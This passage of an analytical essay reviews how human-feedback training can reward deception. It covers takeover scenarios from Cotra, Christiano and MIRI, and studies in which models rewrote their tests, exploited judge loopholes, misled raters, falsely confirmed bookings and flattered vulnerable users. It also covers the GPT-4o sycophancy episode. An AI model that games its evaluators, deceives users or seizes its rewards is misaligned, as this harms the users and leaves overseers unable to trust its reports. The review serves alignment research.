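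Cotra doubts that fixing each failure removes the incentive behind it. Developers can hire more careful raters, or lay traps and punish a model that falls for them, but these measures only slightly change the training game for a model that plays it. The *Appendices* describe a hypothetical school in which sixth-graders judge how honestly a model treats third-graders, ninth-graders judge how it treats sixth-graders, and so on. The model might learn always to expect a wiser judge. But the developers must eventually run out of wiser people, and a model that knows this only has to satisfy the last group. If the Catholic Church had trained an AI in the 1400s with its best scholars as raters, they still would not have rewarded it for reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun.

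Cotra thinks the same measures would get rid of the great majority of everyday failures, such as prejudiced remarks or deleted code. Traps should also make a model less willing to misbehave even when nobody is watching, because it can't always tell a trap from a real opportunity. If developers catch a model trying to escape their control and give it a large negative reward, they make detectable attempts rarer. But Cotra worries that this training may also favour models that wait until they can succeed, since those models would avoid the punishment.

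Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario in which correction works well at first and then gradually stops working. Some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to tell whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has helped that person find out what is true, and easier to count reported crimes than actual ones. Machine learning is very good at achieving measurable goals because it can try enormous numbers of strategies. For a while, people notice when a measure has gone wrong, improve it and forbid the worst abuses. Later, the world becomes too complicated for anyone to do this by reasoning alone, so people hand the job of correction to AI systems, which learn it by trial and error against some other measurable goal. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

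When feedback is slow, people can fail to correct a mistake even if nobody is hiding anything. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly in every test. The damage to people appeared only after decades of large-scale use. An AI's advice could also have harmful effects that appear only later, and a rater who scored it the day it was given would approve.

A second commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the clearest explanation of what a jump adds. The commenter argues that the real trouble is an irreversible catastrophe, which puts a deadline on correction. If N is the number of rounds developers get before the deadline, N is zero in an extreme fast takeoff. In a slow one it is larger but still finite, and the problem keeps changing between rounds because the models do. Wentworth agreed with the comment. A jump is therefore only the worst case of a shortage of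 time, and ruling one out shows that N is greater than zero, but not that it is large enough. How much time there may be depends on the speed of progress, which a later section discusses.

In a separate argument, Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. His model is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, and for tens of thousands of years their desires served that end well enough. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people acquired contraception and much else, and the link between their desires and having descendants failed in several ways at once. Developers can learn from safeguards that fail one at a time, but if many fail together in a system that is already dangerous, they may learn nothing in time. This argument does require a jump, but it applies to any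 safeguard, including ones that have nothing to do with ratings.

### From bad to catastrophic

People have always shaped their work to please whoever judges it. Cotra gives students, employees, consultants and politicians as examples, and accepts that if models merely told raters what they wanted to hear, the harm would be limited. Wentworth says large organisations similarly hide problems at every level, and thinks the only reason this hasn't killed everyone is that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities. The sixth premise therefore requires a model much more powerful than today's companies and officials, but the model need not have become that powerful suddenly.

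Tyre asks why ratings that are only a little wrong should be lethal, when one would expect to lose only a little value where they are wrong. The other speaker replies that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are roughly right in familiar situations and wildly wrong in others, which a powerful AI will reach. The speaker's example is a model in a simulated world that could lock its raters into suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button. The real raters outside the simulation would punish this, so the model refrains and training reinforces its restraint. But if the model has learned to pursue high ratings, the same calculation will favor locking the real raters into such suits once it can.

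The argument works only if the strong version of the first premise is true and the model has learned to pursue ratings for their own sake. The dialogue treats these as separate questions. Yudkowsky's item 20 describes what would happen if a system maximised human ratings perfectly, but leaves open whether training would produce such a system. A model that had learned ordinary good habits from the same ratings, along with a tendency to flatter, could irritate people for years without doing much harm.

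The catastrophe in Cotra's essay begins when a company releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of its model to do scientific research. The copies work so fast that people checking on them are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. Raters can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward crude signs of success such as rising profits. At some point, the models can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. The story assumes that companies race ahead and take only obvious precautions. It also assumes a very sharp takeoff, in which decades of innovation happen within months. Cotra didn't expect progress to be that fast, but the sharp takeoff makes the story simpler to tell, and Cotra believed the argument would also apply to slower, more likely scenarios. In this account, the incentive to deceive is the same at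 either speed, but a faster takeoff increases the risk. Cotra found the fast version significantly scarier because it leaves less time to develop safer methods or experiment on earlier models.

Christiano describes a catastrophe that does not require such rapid progress. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints. Investors who want to improve the world receive convincing reports of improvements that never took place. Each step resembles something institutions already do, and people do get richer for a time. Eventually, human reasoning has too little influence to change course. The second half of the essay adds a separate danger, that training will produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that serves them. Those systems could cause a sudden collapse at the first moment when people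 could not recover, perhaps during a war or after a cyberattack, even if the systems had improved smoothly until then. Christiano wrote that fast progress would make all this worse, and was frightened even of a transition lasting several years.

Yudkowsky and MIRI rely on what they call the first critical try. Some AI system will be the first that could destroy humanity if it were so inclined, and a mistake with that system allows no second attempt. Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to this, and thinks a hundred years of unlimited retries would be enough to solve the problem. The argument does not require a jump, since a capability that rises by 1% a month will also cross that threshold eventually. Smooth progress could let developers learn more from the last system before the threshold, since it will be nearly the same as the first one after it. Yudkowsky answers that the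 two may still behave differently. A system that could not have won a fight with its creators had no reason to start one, so its good behaviour reveals little about what its successor will do. Behaviour could then change suddenly without a jump in capability, but this requires a system that plans ahead, which is a good deal more than a policy that has learned to please raters.

MIRI does expect a jump as well. It argues that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, and cites the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professional to never losing one against the best. But MIRI's complaint about human ratings depends little on this expectation. MIRI considers choosing the wrong goal a lesser difficulty than not knowing how to give an AI any chosen goal, which means that even flawless ratings would leave developers with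 a system that has a different goal. A critic's essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, likewise identifies the core of MIRI's case as the claim that AI will become far more powerful than it was in training and will have options it never had there. Showing that progress will be gradual would seriously weaken that case, but it wouldn't affect MIRI's remark about raters who can't follow what they are rating.

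## When fooling the rater pays better than doing the task

Whether misleading outputs earn more reward than honest work depends on how often the policy is right and how often raters approve wrong answers. A small model shows how these two rates interact. Its numbers are hypothetical, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

### Two strategies and one rater

Suppose every answer is simply correct or wrong. The policy is correct with probability c, and the rater approves a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The average approval is then

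approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

The policy can follow a truth-seeking strategy or a persuasive one. Under the truth-seeking strategy, it puts its effort into working out the answer. It is correct 70% of the time, and its mistakes are obvious enough that the rater approves only 20% of them. Under the persuasive strategy, it puts much of that effort into a confident tone and well-chosen evidence, so it is correct only 50% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot. The rater approves 90% of correct answers under either strategy.

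Truth-seeking earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Persuasion earns 0.45 + 0.5f, which is more than 0.69 once f exceeds 0.48.

| Persuasive mistakes approved (f) | Approval for truth-seeking | Approval for persuasion | Accuracy of the favoured strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 70% |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.675 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 50% |

If f rises gradually from 0.40 to 0.50 over several generations of models, each slightly more convincing than the last, accuracy stays at 70% until f passes 0.48. Then the favoured strategy changes, and accuracy falls to 50% while approval rises from 0.69 to 0.70. A developer who tracks only approval will think the new model is a little better. The gradual rise in f has caused an abrupt change in behaviour without a jump in capability.

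But the policy may also get better at the task. If the truth-seeking strategy is correct 90% of the time, it earns 0.83, and persuasion earns more only if the rater approves more than 76% of persuasive mistakes. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for f is 1.4c − 0.5, so each percentage point of honest accuracy raises the threshold by 1.4 points. If c rises from 0.7 to 0.9 over the same generations in which f rises to 0.50, the policy never switches to persuasion. Greater competence can therefore favor either honesty or persuasion, depending on whether the policy improves faster at the task or at making its mistakes look right.

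The protection is weaker if raters can't recognise good work. Suppose the policy's correct answers become so unfamiliar that the rater approves only 70% of them under either strategy. Truth-seeking at 90% accuracy then earns 0.65, and persuasion earns more once f exceeds 0.60 instead of 0.76. An ability gap can therefore do harm even if raters get no worse at catching mistakes.

### Why a mostly accurate rater may not be enough

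The formula is equivalent to f + c × (t − f). If the rater approved the same share of mistakes whatever strategy produced them, and t was greater than f, the more accurate strategy would always earn more approval, even from a very careless rater.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in this more favourable case. It groups a policy's possible answers to a problem into recurring approaches. Approaches that earn more reward than average become more common and the others become rarer, much as in natural selection. Only the sign of t − f determines whether wrong approaches die out or take over. If it is positive, training moves towards correct answers, and random errors by the evaluator mainly slow this down.

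To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 13% of held-out problems before training. With accurate verdicts it reached 20.8%, and with t − f at 0.7 it reached 18.6%. When t and f were both 0.5, so that the verdicts carried no information, it stayed at 13.4%. Raising f to 0.6 while keeping t at 0.5 reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They suspect that overlong answers, which automatically received no reward, may have contributed to this drop.

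Real evaluators are rarely bad enough to approve wrong answers more often than right ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on software tests that passed some wrong programs but still favoured correct ones on average. In three families of models, wrong programs that passed did not become more common. This is good evidence against the idea that any flaw in an evaluator will come to dominate training. The paper also warns against relying on averages, because the tests for some tasks let through many more wrong programs than the tests for others.

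The persuasive strategy wins in the illustration even though the rater still approves 90% of correct answers and only 50% of persuasive mistakes. It can win because f depends on the strategy, whereas with random flips f would be the same for every strategy. With a human rater, style and emphasis can raise f considerably. The information available to the rater also matters. In a reading-comprehension experiment described in the next section, accuracy rose when evaluators had fuller information.

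Testing the rater beforehand may not reveal the danger. If developers test it on answers from a truth-seeking policy, they will measure f as 0.20 and conclude that they have a wide safety margin. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with two possible outputs, where RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive during training.

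### When honest work is hard

If competence keeps policies honest, they should cheat more on tasks they can't do. Wu and Tang (2026) tested this fairly directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. At first, both models tried to tamper by replacing the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. After about ten training steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to tampering, this time replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail.

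When Wu and Tang swapped in easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering. Llama solved fewer of them and did go back to tampering. They then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. The second experiment is more convincing because it changes how much honest work is rewarded without changing the problems. However, few developers would let a model edit its own tests, and Wu and Tang present their setup as a stress test.

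The training method can also make a policy more likely to exploit a rater's flaws on hard problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with AI judges as the only source of reward. Some of the judges accepted a bare opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy learned to exploit such a flaw on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The method scores each answer against seven others to the same problem. On a hard problem, where most answers fail, an accepted trick stands out, and training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy problem.

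Models show the same tendency after training ends. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles that they could solve or cheat at, and made the puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests and lower on the hidden ones, though the stronger models dropped less. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the program.

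One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But a weak model that doesn't cheat but fails to make its software's features work together also produces a gap between the scores. Part of stronger models' advantage may therefore come from greater skill rather than greater honesty. Either way, a developer who sees only the visible tests gets software that looks better than it is.

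### Thresholds in trained systems

The classic evidence for abrupt switches comes from 2022, when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) with rewards that differed from what the designers wanted. They varied the size of the agent's neural network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent had begun to behave in a qualitatively different way.

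In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto a highway, but networks past a certain size learned to hold cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the waiting cars stuck. This closely resembles the flip in the illustration, but the agents were small networks trained from scratch, and the flaw was in a written formula rather than a person's judgment.

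Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) later found something similar in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, they trained coding models against incomplete tests with three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compared as equal to anything. At the end of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model cheated on 8% of problems, a 7-billion-parameter model on 48% and a 14-billion-parameter model on 65%. The researchers describe this as a threshold, but three sizes so far apart can't show how sudden the change is. A steady rise between the smallest two would fit the figures equally well.

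Within a single training run, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a complete set of tests rose to 49% by about step 100 and then collapsed to 12%, while its score on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. Sustained cheating began around step 164. About 40 steps earlier, the model had become much better at explaining, when asked, why a given cheating program would fail the task but pass the tests. So a gradual change that developers could measure came before the abrupt change in behaviour. Likewise, anyone in the illustration who measured f on persuasive answers in each generation could see it approaching 0.48.

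True quality doesn't always fall when cheating starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), it dropped in two of the models and levelled off in two others. A threshold can also be an amount of optimisation rather than a level of capability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies choosing outputs by an imperfect score. It proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that as the selection gets stricter, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. The same model can therefore be safe with light optimisation and do worse with more.

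### Penalties, exploration and mixtures

The illustration leaves out the chance of getting caught. Suppose developers later audit 10% of approved answers and subtract one point for each mistake they find. At f = 0.50, a quarter of all persuasive answers are approved mistakes, compared with 6% of truth-seeking ones. The audit therefore lowers the reward for persuasion from 0.70 to 0.675 and the reward for truth-seeking only from 0.69 to 0.684, so truth-seeking again earns more. A modest penalty is enough here because the two rewards are nearly equal, but the auditors must catch mistakes that the rater missed.

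Wu and Tang built a penalty of this general kind, reducing the reward when the model's internal activity resembled the pattern associated with taking shortcuts. This suppressed tampering more robustly than steering the model's activity while it wrote. Good rewards may not erase what a model has learned, though. Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete tests, and its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. When they brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

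The illustration also assumes that the policy has both strategies to choose from, but a policy may rarely or never try a given trick. A trick that works 90% of the time but appears once in 10,000 answers earns far less reward than one that works half the time and appears once in a hundred. Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often each of 14 tricks worked by how often it appeared. In all 12 of their main runs in which the policy exploited a judge, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest product. Ranking the tricks by the judge's error rate alone identified the right one in only six of those runs.

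They had to plant the tricks in the policy's earlier training to get this result. On its own, the policy had produced only 19 such answers in about 175,000, and it never exploited the judge in runs without planted tricks. Limited exploration can therefore keep a policy from exploiting even a large flaw in its evaluator, at least until the policy can find a trick by reasoning.

Finally, a policy need not commit itself to one strategy. Developers often penalise a policy for moving far from its behaviour before RLHF. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under the standard penalty, in which the probability of an output is proportional to

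starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Apply this to the two strategies, with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.05. As f goes from 0.40 to 0.50, the share of persuasive answers rises from 31% to 55%, and accuracy slips from about 64% to 59%. The sudden drop has become a slope. Rad and colleagues likewise find that the penalty replaces their sharp flip with a stable mixture, but it can't make a misleading evaluator informative.

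A policy could also work hard on every problem and turn to persuasion only when it fails. If this doesn't reduce its accuracy, it is correct 70% of the time and the rater approves half of its mistakes, so it earns 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, more than either pure strategy. Persuasion increases its reward once the rater approves more than 20% of persuasive mistakes, well below the 48% threshold. Because accuracy doesn't fall, a developer who measures only accuracy won't notice that the remaining mistakes have become harder for people to catch.

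## Evidence from models trained on human approval

In the illustration, training favors persuasion once raters approve enough of its mistakes. Few experiments have tested on real people whether training on approval makes mistakes more convincing. The best known is described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and had people judge each model's outputs before and after RLHF.

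### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In the reading task, each question came with two possible answers, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages with no time limit. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

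The judges were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and ten programmers, who were computing and engineering students. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, didn't tell the judges which version of the model had produced an output, and dropped people who did badly or were careless in a trial round. These judges were probably better than the raters many companies get.

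Training used three rewards, two for the reading task and one for programming. One of the reading rewards came from a model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other came from a model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. There weren't enough ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated a human rater. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The simulated rater agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between people.

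| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The study's usually quoted figures, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are the percentage-point increases in the first and last rows. In the approval formula, f went up and c stayed about the same. The comparison of wrong outputs used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which rules out the explanation that RLHF merely moved the mistakes to questions that were harder to judge.

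In the first reading setting, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. That is worse than random guessing, though the comparison is a little unfair because "I'm not sure" counted as disapproval, and so as an error whenever the answer was right. The raters were still trying. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

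The raters' comments give some idea of how the models changed. Before RLHF, the reading model often switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented plausible statistics. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, raters approved a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and they found the error easily.

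As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models answered correctly more often, and they misled raters far less when they were wrong. So mistakes became more convincing mostly because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### The story the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the reading experiment but found that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They attributed this to the original code, in which almost no component of the training loop received the story.

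The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut the text off after fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it found too little to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. A policy in this position usually can't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it anyway, so the policy can learn little except how to sound right.

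They then reran the training and gave both models the full story. The policy now had to read longer texts, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

This seriously weakens the reading result, though less than the headline numbers suggest. Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward model, which didn't produce the 24.1-point figure. They argue that the other reading setting must have the same fault, which seems right because its reward model was itself trained without passages. They didn't rerun the programming task. In that task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs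 that people find hard to read. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming effect.

There was also no new human study. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing on the 28% it gets wrong, and the only way to find out is to have people judge those wrong answers.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new policy and instructions but removed the passages again. Accuracy fell back to about the level of guessing, as expected, but it didn't decline while the reward rose, which is how they define reward hacking. The missing passages therefore can't be the whole explanation for the original result. Either the newer base model or the new instructions also made a difference, and the team didn't have the computing budget to find out which. They take this as a sign that the original finding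 was fragile. That is a fair reading, but their criterion is stricter than the one Wen and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues were concerned that approval rose while correctness stayed the same, and a policy that keeps guessing while its reward rises fits that description quite well.

In a reply published with the forum version of the re-examination, Wen's team say the flaws in the reward models are part of the design. They argue that a reward model that isn't given the article simulates a person who can't check a long article in three minutes. They add that common training software also truncates texts, and that only the richest companies can afford to train on long ones. They stand by the description "unintended" because they never asked for deception or rewarded it directly.

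Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explained any of this. An appendix table in the original paper does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, and the policy did see part of the passage, so a reader could hardly have drawn the right conclusion. The critics add that judges in the earlier experiments that supplied the ratings had other help when they couldn't see the story, such as a tool that verified quotations. The critics have the stronger argument about what counts as a standard set-up, since no sensible developer would train a model to answer questions about stories that it can't read. The reply is more persuasive about raters, who often do judge work whose sources they have no time to check.

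### Missing information, not superior ability

The dispute matters more to the size of the effect than to the choice between a gap and a jump. On either side's account, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody would call more able than the teachers and programmers it misled. The raters had an effort gap, because they were given three minutes and reading one of the passages at an ordinary pace takes about fifteen. The reward model and the policy both had an information gap.

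The two teams disagree about how normal such gaps are. If Chandna and colleagues are right, the reading result came from a fault that competent developers would fix, and the fix required only an evaluator that could see the text, not a more capable one. If Wen's team are right, human raters are usually short of time, and the fault reasonably simulates that shortage. Defenders of gradual progress can accept either answer, but the first fits their view much better.

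The repair changed two things at once. With the whole story, the policy could work out the answer and the reward model could check it, so the rerun doesn't show which change mattered more. The control run by Wen and colleagues hints at an answer, because their policy became more accurate when the reward followed the truth. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy must have had something it could learn, and the reward model's inability to check answers explains more of the failure. The difference will matter on harder tasks, where a policy may be able to find the right answer while its evaluator still can't check it.

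Neither experiment says much about that situation. Anyone who can read English and has fifteen minutes to spare can settle these questions.

### Users and paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in real products. But they question whether it happens much in standard RLHF, which relies on paid annotators, because the known cases in products involve feedback from users.

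An annotator follows instructions, usually judges answers to somebody else's question, and has little reason to care whether the model flatters the person who asked. A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a conversation about their own plans and opinions, often before finding out whether the advice was good. Companies like user feedback because it is free and plentiful. Users also have the advantage that they may eventually learn whether an answer was true, such as whether a hotel room the model described exists, but this helps training only if they come back to report it.

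*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examines the danger of training on user feedback. It shares an author, Micah Carroll, with the re-examination. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained the chatbot to imitate the conversations that got the best feedback and avoid those that got the worst. The conversations covered four topics: personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The chatbot behaved well at first, apart from some of its advice on risky decisions, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four.

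The booking conversations contain an information gap similar to the one Lang and colleagues analysed in the CUDA example. The chatbot tries to book a table and gets an error message that the user can't see. Users tend to react badly to hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In other conversations it learned to say what pleased the user. For example, it assured a chef recovering from addiction that taking a small dose of heroin before an important review was a great idea.

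In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot still learned to treat the two groups differently, because it could see notes about each user's character. In a test with two nearly identical prompts, a chef admitted to shouting at a colleague over a minor mistake. When the notes described the chef as independent, the chatbot suggested looking for the causes of the stress. When they described the chef as gullible, it blamed the chef's staff and family for being weak and incompetent and recommended more dominance. When Williams and colleagues made half the users exploitable, the chatbot could often identify them from subtler clues in what they wrote, though sometimes with more difficulty.

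So high average feedback quality gives little protection if the policy can distinguish between the people giving it. The main reason to expect paid annotators to be safer is that the policy normally has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection weakens when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

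The study's obvious weakness is that its users were simulated, and the exploitable ones were told what to like. It shows what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues cited the human experiment by Wen's team as support for their results, arguing that annotators should be harder to fool than users. The re-examination has since weakened that support, though the programming result still provides some.

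### GPT-4o in April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update is better evidence about real users, but OpenAI's explanation of it is more tentative than the usual retelling. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The company believes that the reward for users' clicks and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user). OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

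According to the account of the release decision, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results from tests and users than to the testers' unease, and went ahead with the release.

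OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user comparisons look good.

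Critics can point out that real approval favoured a worse model and that the company had counted this approval as evidence in the model's favour. Defenders can reply that the fault lasted only days and that staff spotted it from early use, including users' feedback. The episode involved no jump in capability. The update was one of five in about a year, and OpenAI describes the five as mostly changes to personality and helpfulness.

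### Is human approval really the cause?

More recent models still tell people what they want to hear. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong or different answer. The model's accuracy rose from 59.6% with no special instructions to 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, so it could evidently do much better than it did by default.

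They then let about 400 people use the model to discuss political questions or get comments on their emails. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the default, and they trusted it less. Training on those ratings would push a model in the wrong direction, away from the accuracy-first version. But versions instructed to be more sycophantic earned no better ratings than the default, so the ratings wouldn't clearly push a model towards extreme flattery. Participants also discussed questions such as a four-day working week, where neither side is simply correct. Naveed and Fain therefore show only that people liked the more accurate assistant's manner less, not that they preferred false answers.

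None of this proves that human ratings originally made the model sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in three families of open models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. Most of it arose before any training on preferences, during pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on example answers. Across three tests and three families, training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases, in the OLMo 3 model's agreement with users' opinions, came mainly after preference training, in a stage that used automatic checks to determine rewards.

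This counts against treating sycophancy as the signature of RLHF, but it doesn't show that RLHF plays no part, for two reasons. First, these developers trained on fixed collections of comparisons, so the policy could not try new outputs on an evaluator and keep the ones that worked. Second, the example answers may reflect earlier ratings. OpenAI, for one, says its example answers were written by humans or existing models, and ratings may have shaped how those models answer.

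Results also depend on the test used. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models and found two behaviours with different origins. Every model that had only been through pre-training already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. But those models largely kept their answers when the user merely objected, while every version with later training gave way more often. Yang and colleagues had found high rates of giving way even at the start, using SycEval, a benchmark in which a user's objections escalate and end with a citation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that the benchmark varies the timing and the strength of the objection together, which may explain part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues can't attribute the second behaviour to human ratings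 either, since later training also includes example answers.

A formal result helps to fit these findings together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction in which training moves a model depends on whether agreeing answers earn more reward, on average, than the model's other answers. Write p for the share of answers that agree with the user before training on preferences. Under the standard penalty from the previous section, a light amount of training changes that share by roughly

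p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing) / β

If agreeing with the user earns the same average reward as not agreeing, training doesn't change how sycophantic the model is, whatever its starting point. If agreeing earns more, the effect is largest for a model that agrees about half the time, because it depends on p × (1 − p), where p is how often the model agrees. This is 0.24 at 60% and only 0.07 at 92%. One model tested by Yang and colleagues already sided with users' opinions 92% of the time before training on preferences, so biased ratings could add little. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Human approval therefore seems to amplify sycophancy rather than being its only source.

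### Catching and repairing it

None of these cases required a superhuman model, and in most of them the fault was obvious to anyone with slightly better information than the rater. The full set of tests exposed the bad programs, and the booking system's error message showed that the confirmations were false. An outside team found the missing stories by reading the code and asking why a model kept answering B.

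But checks that developers might have expected to work sometimes failed. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the model that had learned from the flawed reward, it did little better than chance. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative chatbots and often saw no increase. For the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, the scores matched those from before training.

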